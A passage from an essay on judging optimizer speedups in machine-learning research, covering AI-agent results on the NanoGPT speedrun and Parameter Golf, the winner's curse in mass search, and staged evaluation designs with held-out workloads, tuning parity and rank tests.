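Step counts can also depend on where in the learning-rate schedule the loss reaches the target. In one of the later recipes, the agents planned the schedule for 3,050 steps, but the loss crossed the target at about step 2,920, so the score was taken before the schedule finished. A person training a model would normally let the schedule finish, so the ranking at the crossing point may not match the ranking of finished models.

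Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a larger set of tests, with 153 autonomous runs across 18 AI models. Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best result, 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap between the 3,290-step baseline and the human record, by then 2,600. Fable 5 searched for 8.7 days and had reached 3,010 steps after the first 24 hours. Other models' best results came from much shorter searches, some under a day, so the ranking of AI models partly reflects how long each one searched.

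### How mass search fits a recipe to one task

Automated search makes selection effects larger because an agent can test many candidates. Suppose an agent ran one unchanged optimizer 10,000 times with different seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.0013 in the loss, the best run's loss would be about 0.005 below the average, an improvement equivalent to at least 75 steps. That is more than the 60 steps by which Claude Code beat the human record. The best run would also pass the single-run version of the significance rule, which requires a margin of 0.004.

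Rerunning the winner with new seeds exposes this kind of luck. METR did this on the main speedrun, after giving six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the 78th record, a time of about 86 seconds. It reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, had seemed to make progress, but their final programs were no faster than the baseline in the reruns. The two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, kept gains of about 1.5% and 1%.

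New seeds don't expose a recipe that fits the task too closely. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the changes behind these gains:

| Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter schedule with more time in the last stage | 0.6–0.8% | Accept |
| Faster data loading | 0.4% | Accept |
| Averaging the output layer's weights for the final check | 0.5% | Accept |
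| Shorter attention window in the last stage | 0.6% | Accept, but less general |
| Training past the end of the schedule until the loss touches the target | 0.55% | Reject as brittle |
| Freezing part of the network once the loss is within about 0.001 of the target | 0.5% | Reject as brittle |

Both rejected changes save time in this contest and depend on knowing exactly where its finish line is. Real training runs usually have no such line. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only 50–60% of the speedup. Many of the acceptable ideas were small adjustments that the maintainer considered "less useful for helping out on other models". GPT-5.5 alone had produced about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings.

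The earlier formula for the winner's curse helps to explain why these adjustments might not carry over. Let γ be the spread of the true general effects among the changes an agent tries, and τ the spread of their workload interactions. If the agent runs enough seeds to make noise negligible, and both effects follow normal distributions, the share of a measured gain that carries over on average is

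γ² / (γ² + τ²)

If the two spreads are equal, half the gain carries over. If τ is twice γ, a fifth does. The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula, so searching through 10,000 changes instead of ten does not by itself lower the share that carries over. But the larger search produces a larger measured gain, so the amount that will disappear on other tasks is also larger.

The share can be lower for some types of candidate. A new update rule may help or hurt on many workloads, so its γ could be fairly large. Moving the end of a schedule by 60 steps has little general effect, so most of its gain on one task is probably interaction. As agents run out of larger ideas and turn to fine adjustments, each further step saved is weaker evidence about other tasks. No one has measured γ or τ for speedrun entries, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

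### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest had a different limit. Participants had ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs to train a language model that, together with its training code, fit into 16 megabytes. The model with the lowest held-out loss on FineWeb won. To set a record, participants had to lower the loss by at least 0.005 nats, the unit of loss in the earlier examples, and show with repeated runs that the improvement passed this threshold at p < 0.01.

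This rule is stricter than Track 3's in one respect, because it requires a minimum improvement over the previous record. On Track 3, where 0.001 in loss corresponds to at least 15 steps, a similar threshold would rule out gains of less than about 75 steps. HyMUON's 50-step improvement might not have qualified. Such a minimum stops contestants from setting a series of records with tiny changes, but it also excludes some real gains.

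According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions in eight weeks. OpenAI reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard and checked that it had been a record when it was submitted. Reproduction protects against lucky runs, false reports and missing code. It doesn't test whether an entry's advantage depends on the workload, because OpenAI used the same data and the same limits as the contestants.

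The vast majority of participants mentioned using AI agents, and many submissions were small changes to the leading entries. Good ideas spread quickly this way, but agents also sometimes copied and built on methods from entries that broke the rules and scored unusually well. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions and had to use an AI program to flag those that needed human review.

Copying also makes the entries less independent as evidence. If 50 leading entries contain the same optimizer change, they may all derive from one recipe whose other settings suit that change. The evidence would be stronger if contestants successfully added the change to separately developed recipes, but a single leaderboard does little to encourage this.

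### Whether contest gains carry over

Muon is the best evidence that a contest can find something generally useful. Developers of some of the largest models have adopted it, although a commenter on Larry Dial's *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) doubted that the speedrun would help well-funded companies. But the contest was a poor guide to the size of the gain, since Muon's lead over AdamW was much smaller when Wen and colleagues tested larger models.

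PhysMuon, a more recent Muon variant, has been tested more widely. Hu and colleagues designed it without an automated search. Its main change is to combine a fast and a slow moving average of past gradients, and it also takes smaller steps where gradients are noisier. On the contest's model, it reached the target in 3,085 steps. Adding only the two averages to a record recipe cut the step count from 2,690 to 2,635. An independent repeat on another GPU took 2,645 steps, so the 55-step gain is clearly larger than the 10-step difference between repeats.

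The researchers then tested PhysMuon outside the contest's workload. After 3,250 steps, PhysMuon's loss was 0.011 lower than Muon's on the 124-million-parameter model and 0.018 lower on one with 302 million. They also trained two networks that predict the forces between atoms, one under four sets of training conditions and the other under a single set. PhysMuon lowered the average force error by 7% to 21% and did better in all 23 paired runs.

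These results make it unlikely that PhysMuon works only on the speedrun. But they come from the method's own developers, who chose the extra tasks and describe most of the Muon baselines for atomic forces as tuned for momentum. Poorly chosen values for the baselines' other settings could therefore explain part of the 7–21%. The consistent direction of the results across such different data is still better evidence of a general effect than another 50 steps on Track 3 would be.

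There is less evidence for improvements that AI agents find. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) present Arbor, an agent system that separates development tests from held-out tests. The agent can use the development score freely while it searches, but it keeps a change only if the held-out score also improves. Jin and colleagues point out that searches without this split are prone to overfitting. On six tasks, including Track 3, Arbor got better held-out results than Codex and Claude Code with the same resources.

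For Track 3, the held-out test used two seeds that the agent had not searched on. The test can catch a result that depends on lucky seeds, but it keeps the same model, text and target loss, so a recipe that fits those too closely would still pass. Arbor also uses the held-out score to decide whether to keep each change, so after many decisions the two seeds are no longer fully independent of the search.

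*OPTScientist* (2026) separates the search from the test further. Its agents choose an optimizer using proxy runs that need little compute. The researchers then use it to train a language model for 3,000 steps on about 3 billion tokens of educational web text, and compare it with other optimizers on the same data. This can reveal an optimizer that does well only in the proxy runs, a common risk when agents screen thousands of candidates. Even a clear win would apply to only one model and one collection of text, so it would not show how the optimizer performs on images, speech or much larger language models.

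## Evaluation designs that separate real gains from artefacts

Testing on unseen seeds, as Arbor did, guards against one kind of false gain. To find out whether an optimizer is better in general, researchers have to guard against all of them. Suppose a team's optimizer, Nova, reached a loss 0.012 lower than AdamW's on one small language model. The team wants to know the general effect G, but the gap is the sum of G, the workload interaction W, the tuning difference T and the seed noise S.

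### Fixing the claim and the plan

The team first writes down the claim it intends to show, including the workloads, the measure and the smallest gain worth having. For example, it might claim that Nova reaches the final loss of a well-tuned AdamW with at least 5% less data, on average, when training language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, code or scientific papers. This claim doesn't cover image classifiers, and establishing it takes more than a win on one collection of web text. Fixing the scope in advance prevents the team from later narrowing the claim to the cases in which Nova happened to win. *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends also stating the null hypothesis before collecting data. In this example, the null hypothesis is that Nova's average gain is zero or negative.

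The plan lists the workloads, the main measure, the tuning procedure, the number of seeds, the treatment of crashed runs and the statistical test. This removes most of the choices that researchers could otherwise make after seeing the results.

Preregistration lets outsiders check that researchers made their plan before running the experiment. According to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), researchers enter their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a site such as the Open Science Framework, which adds a time stamp, and then follow the plan as closely as they can. According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), the practice comes from clinical trials, and researchers should report any departures from the plan in the final paper. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites two workshops on preregistration at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning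 conference, in 2020 and 2021.

For deep learning, *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests preregistering the range of hyperparameters to search, or at least the tuning method. It also notes that even psychologists disagree about whether preregistration suits the development of new methods. Nova's developers could not have planned every experiment before they had a working optimizer, but they can experiment freely and then register only the final test.

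The time stamp on a registered plan doesn't prove that the team hadn't already run the test in private, and the plan can still contain a weak baseline. Outside reviewers who read the plan before the runs begin may catch a weak baseline while it is easy to fix.

### Tuning both methods

The team then tunes both methods on every workload, giving each method the same number of tries but its own search range. This removes most of T. For AdamW, Ranganath recommends attending to the learning rate, weight decay, gradient clipping, numerical precision and which weights to exempt from weight decay.

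Unequal tuning can also handicap the new method. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaced AdamW with Muon but kept learning rates that earlier developers had tuned for AdamW, and it describes its results as a lower bound on Muon's potential. A win under these conditions is good evidence for Muon, but a loss would be weak evidence against it, and the size of the measured difference is unreliable in both cases.

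The shape of the learning-rate schedule needs tuning too. Wen and colleagues varied it for Muon on their 130-million-parameter model at 8× Chinchilla. The final loss was 3.296 when the learning rate fell over the last 80% of the run and 3.334 when it fell over only the last 20%. That difference of 0.038 is larger than Muon's 0.022 lead over AdamW at the same model size and training length, so someone who gave Muon the shorter decay would have concluded that AdamW was better.

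Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, followed much of the procedure that Nova's team needs. They compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two small vision transformers, one trained on evenly sized image classes and the other on very uneven ones. They tried 23 settings per optimizer on each workload, then ran the best setting with five seeds. Each tuning run was a fifth as long as a final run, so 23 of them took about as much training as five full runs.

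Short tuning runs can lead to the wrong setting, because the best learning rate may change with training length. Akhtar and colleagues also chose settings by the average loss over the whole run, which favors settings that make fast early progress. Nova's team could use short runs to narrow the search and then compare the best few settings in full-length runs.

A smaller tuning budget can also change the result. Akhtar and colleagues estimated the effect by drawing at random from their 23 settings. With only one try, Muon's average loss over the run was 13.7% worse than with its best setting, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With five tries, these gaps fell to 1.7% and 0.4%. People who can try only one or two settings may therefore gain less from Muon than a thoroughly tuned comparison suggests.

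### Complete schedules and wall-clock time

Every run should complete a learning-rate schedule planned for its length, because comparing runs at different stages of decay can make one optimizer falsely appear better. The team should also record training time.

Akhtar and colleagues found that the better optimizer for their language models depended on whether they compared runs at equal data or equal training time. After equal amounts of data, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 pairs of runs. But each Muon step took two to three times as long as an AdamW step. At equal time, AdamW was ahead on both language models, by 7.0% and 3.4% in average loss over the run, while Muon still led by about 20% on both vision models.

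The language result may not apply to larger training runs. Akhtar and colleagues used a basic version of Muon on one GPU, with batches of 4,096 tokens. The time Muon spends on its matrix calculations doesn't depend on the batch size, so it would be a smaller share of each step with larger batches. The comparison also ended when AdamW finished, when Muon was 38% of the way through its schedule on one language model and 47% on the other, with its learning rate still above half its peak. A fairer test at equal time would give Muon a shorter schedule that ended when AdamW's did.

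### Dividing 54 runs between workloads and seeds

Suppose that, after tuning, Nova's team can afford 54 final runs, 27 with each method. As before, the true gain varies between workloads with a standard deviation of 0.010, and each method's loss varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.003. The earlier variance formula gives the standard error of the average gain for each way of dividing the runs:

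| Workloads | Seeds per method on each workload | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.0058 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.0034 |
| 27 | 1 | 0.0021 |

Seed noise alone would give a standard error of 0.0008 in every row, so the whole improvement down the table comes from testing more workloads.

The design in the last row is the most precise, but with only one seed per workload, the team can't measure the noise or recognize an unstable run. It also requires more tuning, because each workload must be tuned separately. Tuning a method on one workload takes 23 short runs, which is about as much training as nine full runs. That adds up to the equivalent of about 83 full runs for nine workloads and almost 250 for 27. Nine workloads with three seeds each are a reasonable compromise.

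The team can find out whether Nova's gain is the same on every workload only by testing several. If it were the same, all four rows would be equally precise, and the team could use whichever workload needed the least compute.

Even a test on nine workloads isn't very sensitive. On the earlier illustrative curve (B = 0.3 and R = 0.6), a 5% saving in data corresponds to a gap of about 0.0095. With nine workloads, a test at the 5% significance level would detect a true gap of that size only about two times in three.

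Giving both methods the same initial weights and data order in each pair of runs can reduce noise. If the paired losses have a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the seed part of the variance by 1 − ρ. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing even when its benefit is uncertain, because it does no harm. They calculate that, for a claim about one workload only, researchers need 29 pairs of runs to detect a method that wins 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false positive and a 5% risk of a false negative.

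### Scale and held-out workloads

The tests should cover the range of model sizes, batch sizes and training lengths in the claim. Otherwise, a gain that exists only in short runs or small models could be mistaken for a general one. Two model sizes, two batch sizes and two training lengths make eight combinations on each dataset. A team that can't run them all could start with a small, short run and then test the largest model, the largest batch and the longest run together, since the effects of changing each separately may not add up to the effect of changing all three. The team should average the results for several sizes of one model on the same text and count them as one workload in the calculation above.

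Some of the workloads should be new to Nova's developers. The developers freeze the code and the tuning procedure before someone else chooses these workloads. This removes the part of W that comes from fitting Nova to its test tasks. If the developers see the results, modify Nova and test again, those workloads no longer count as held out.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often reusing a test leads to accepting false improvements. Over 200 rounds, a language model proposed changes to a program that predicts forest types, and every decision to accept a change used the same evaluation examples. The researchers then checked the accepted changes on 50,000 other examples. Under the worst of the acceptance methods they compared, 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. Their own method, REUSE, accepted no false improvements,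 and its final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

REUSE reveals only whether a change passed, never its score, and it requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. With K candidates per round, a comparison in round t, after p accepted changes, may give a wrong answer with a probability of at most

δ = α / [t(t + 1)(p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)]

Here α is the error rate allowed for the whole search, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds. With α = 0.05 and eight candidates per round, δ falls from 0.0016 in the first round to about 6 × 10⁻²¹ by round 100, after five acceptances. If there are 10,000 evaluation examples and the old and new programs differ on 5% of them, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points.

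Optimizer researchers can't apply this method directly to workloads because nobody has thousands of them. With nine workloads, it is safest to use the held-out ones only once.

Finally, the team reports every result, including crashed runs, abandoned workloads and the settings tried during tuning. Readers can then see whether Nova's average leaves out any failures.

### Statistics across workloads

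Demšar (2006) stresses in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* that the sample size in such a comparison is the number of datasets, not the number of runs or test examples. Nova's team therefore first averages over seeds, which leaves one gap per workload. Suppose the nine gaps, in thousandths of loss, are +25, +19, +16, +14, +11, +9, +2, −4 and −5. Their mean is 9.7 and their standard error is 3.4, so the 95% t-interval runs from 1.8 to 17.6.

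Demšar warns that the t-test assumes normally distributed gaps, which researchers can't check with so few datasets, and that one extreme result can distort it. Demšar instead recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which works as follows:

1. Rank the gaps by size, ignoring their signs. Nova's smallest gap, +2, gets rank 1, and the largest, +25, gets rank 9.
2. Add up the ranks of the losses. The gaps of −4 and −5 have ranks 2 and 3, which add up to 5.
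3. Work out how often chance would give a total this small. If Nova were no better than AdamW, all 512 combinations of signs would be equally likely, and 10 of them would give a total of 5 or less. Counting equally extreme results in AdamW's favor, the p-value is 20/512, or 0.039.

The simpler sign test counts only wins and losses. Seven wins out of nine give a p-value of 0.18, so in this example the evidence depends on Nova's losses being small.

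With five workloads, neither test can reach the usual 5% level, because even five wins out of five give a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or about 0.06. Yet machine-learning papers often use only three to five datasets, according to Bouthillier and colleagues. For so few datasets, they point to a rule by Dror and colleagues (2017), who accept a method only if it improves results on every dataset, after correcting for the number of tests.

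When comparing two methods across many datasets, some researchers count only the wins that are statistically significant on an individual dataset. Demšar argues that this makes the comparison less reliable. If one method beats another by a small, insignificant margin on each of 1,000 datasets, chance could explain any single win, but it is extremely unlikely to explain all 1,000.

Researchers can also use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results with replacement. A hierarchical bootstrap first draws workloads and then draws pairs of runs within each one. Akhtar and colleagues resampled only the runs and kept their four workloads fixed. They found that Muon lowered test loss by 12.3% on average, with a 95% interval of 11.8% to 12.8%. As they note, this interval doesn't cover other tasks. The reductions on the four workloads were 4.8%, 7.0%, 11.5% and 26.0%.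 If the workloads were a random sample, a t-based 95% interval would run from about −3% to 28%.

Bootstrapping over a few workloads tends to give confidence intervals that are too narrow. With nine workloads, the interval is about a fifth narrower than one based on the t-distribution.

### Comparing AdamW with itself

Optimizer papers seldom report how large a gain their evaluation procedure would measure for a method that changes nothing. Companies that run experiments on websites check this with A/A tests, which compare a version of a product with itself, as *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) explains. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) uses such tests to measure how often a metric gives a false positive. In *Practical Batch Bayesian Sampling Algorithms for Online Adaptive Traffic Experimentation* (2023), eBay researchers report that one of their decision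 procedures too often picked a winner when the best versions were equally good.

Nova's team can test for false gains by giving a copy of AdamW a new name and putting it through every step that Nova went through. The copy gets the same tuning budget, the same number of seeds and the same freedom to choose among measures. Any gain it shows over the original is false, whether it comes from luck or from an unequal tuning budget.

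One such comparison can't establish an error rate. Even if the copy showed no false gain in 20 independent comparisons, the true rate could be as high as 14%. To save computing time, the team can store a large set of AdamW runs and repeatedly split them at random into "baseline" and "new method" groups.

The self-comparison measures T and S but not W, because AdamW has no advantage over itself on any workload. A procedure that passes this check can still produce a large gain that exists on only one dataset.

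### Switching off the new component

A new optimizer often comes with other changes. Suppose a new optimizer, Nova, adds a correction term to AdamW's update, but its code also uses a longer warmup and different initial weights. To test the correction, the team sets it to zero, keeps Nova's warmup and initial weights, and retunes. If most of the gain remains, it came from the warmup or the initial weights. The team retunes because removing the correction can change the best learning rate, and a badly tuned version without it would make the correction look more useful than it is.

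Turning off the slow average in the AdEMAMix submission to AlgoPerf would have changed almost nothing, which would have revealed that the submission was really AdamW.

Researchers can also switch a component on for only part of a run. Akhtar and colleagues used AdamW for the first quarter of training and Muon for the rest. On all four workloads, the test loss was lower than with AdamW alone but higher than with Muon throughout. A gain that grows with the amount of Muon is good evidence that Muon causes it. They also found, in a single-seed test on one language model, that cutting the Newton–Schulz iteration from five steps to three reduced training time by 22% and raised the average loss over the run by only 0.7%.

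### Tests run by a third party

When outsiders choose the workloads and run the code, an optimizer's developers cannot leave out bad results or give the baseline less care. AlgoPerf works this way. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) applies a similar separation between developers and evaluators to AI agents that try to improve training algorithms.

Each of their ten tasks starts from the code of an existing research project. An agent has four hours on one GPU to change the code, and can test its ideas on a quick proxy measure as often as it likes. The organizers then take only the code, not any weights the agent trained. On the eight tasks that involve training, they train a new model from scratch for up to 12 hours and score it with an evaluator that the agent can't access. They put the original code through the same procedure.

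Although the agents had the proxy to guide them, 124 of 290 attempts did worse than the original code or produced no usable model. Without a separate final test, some of these changes could have been mistaken for improvements.

The procedure doesn't remove every artefact. On some tasks, the proxy uses part of the final test data. The agents also develop and submit their changes on the same task, so a high score doesn't show that a change would help elsewhere. Many score differences are small enough to be noise. On the programming task, for instance, the original code scored 0.127, and many attempts scored between 0.121 and 0.128.

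The original recipes were also not retuned, so an agent could win by tuning alone. To see how often agents relied on tuning, Chi and colleagues had a language model classify 263 submissions. Of these, 141 changed only things like training length, hyperparameters or the choice of checkpoint. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example through a new loss function or update rule. On a scale where the original code scores 0.1, the first group averaged 0.126 and the second 0.226. But stronger AI systems changed how the model learns more often, which may explain part of the difference.

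### What a smaller budget can establish

The obvious objection is that many university groups can't afford this kind of evaluation. For nine workloads, Nova's team needs 54 final runs and tuning equivalent to about 83 more before it tests larger models. If journals and conferences required this, only large companies could publish new optimizers.

A team can instead work in stages and stop when Nova fails or the money runs out. The compute below is measured in full-length runs of a small model, with 23 short tuning runs per method on each workload.

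| Stage | Added cost | What a win supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tune both methods on one workload, then run each once to the end of its schedule | 11 | Nova deserves more testing |
| Add two seeds per method, and a retuned version of Nova without its new component | 12 | Nova beats a tuned AdamW on this workload, because of the new component |
| Repeat with a larger model, a larger batch and a longer run | Depends on the largest model | The gain holds over this range of scales |
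| Add eight more workloads, with three seeds each | About 120 | Nova has an average gain on workloads of this kind, with an error bar |
| Let outsiders test the frozen method on new workloads | About 15 per workload | The gain extends to tasks that its developers never saw |

Testing in stages saves the most runs when most ideas fail. If nine of ten ideas fail at the first stage, screening all ten takes about 110 runs, whereas fully testing all ten would take nearly 1,400. The surviving idea's first-stage success will be partly due to luck, so the team should leave that result out of the final average.

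Shared baselines would further reduce the compute needed. If one group published carefully tuned AdamW results for a set of workloads, along with the code and every run, other groups using the same setup would need to tune and run only their own method.

A group that stops after the second stage can still publish its result, provided that in the abstract it names the workload and doesn't call Nova a better optimizer in general.

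### Judging a published speedup

Readers usually can't repeat an experiment, but many papers contain enough information for these checks:

1. Look up the gap in loss behind the speedup. In language-model pretraining, a gap below about 0.008 between single runs may be seed noise.
2. Find AdamW's learning rate and the number of settings the researchers tried. GPT-3's rate of 0.0006 is far too low for a model with about 100 million parameters.
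3. Check that both methods finished their learning-rate schedules.
4. Look for training time as well as steps or tokens.
5. Count the independent workloads, and don't take error bars from seeds as a substitute for more of them.
6. Look for a retuned version without the new component. If there isn't one, the gain may come from another part of the recipe.
7. Find out who chose the workloads, and when. A dated plan or an outside test makes it less likely that the developers left out failures.

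A paper that passes the first four checks gives good evidence of a gain on the workload it tested. Readers who train something very similar may need little more evidence. Other readers will often learn more from running the first stage in the table above on a small version of their own task than from another seed on the paper's benchmark.
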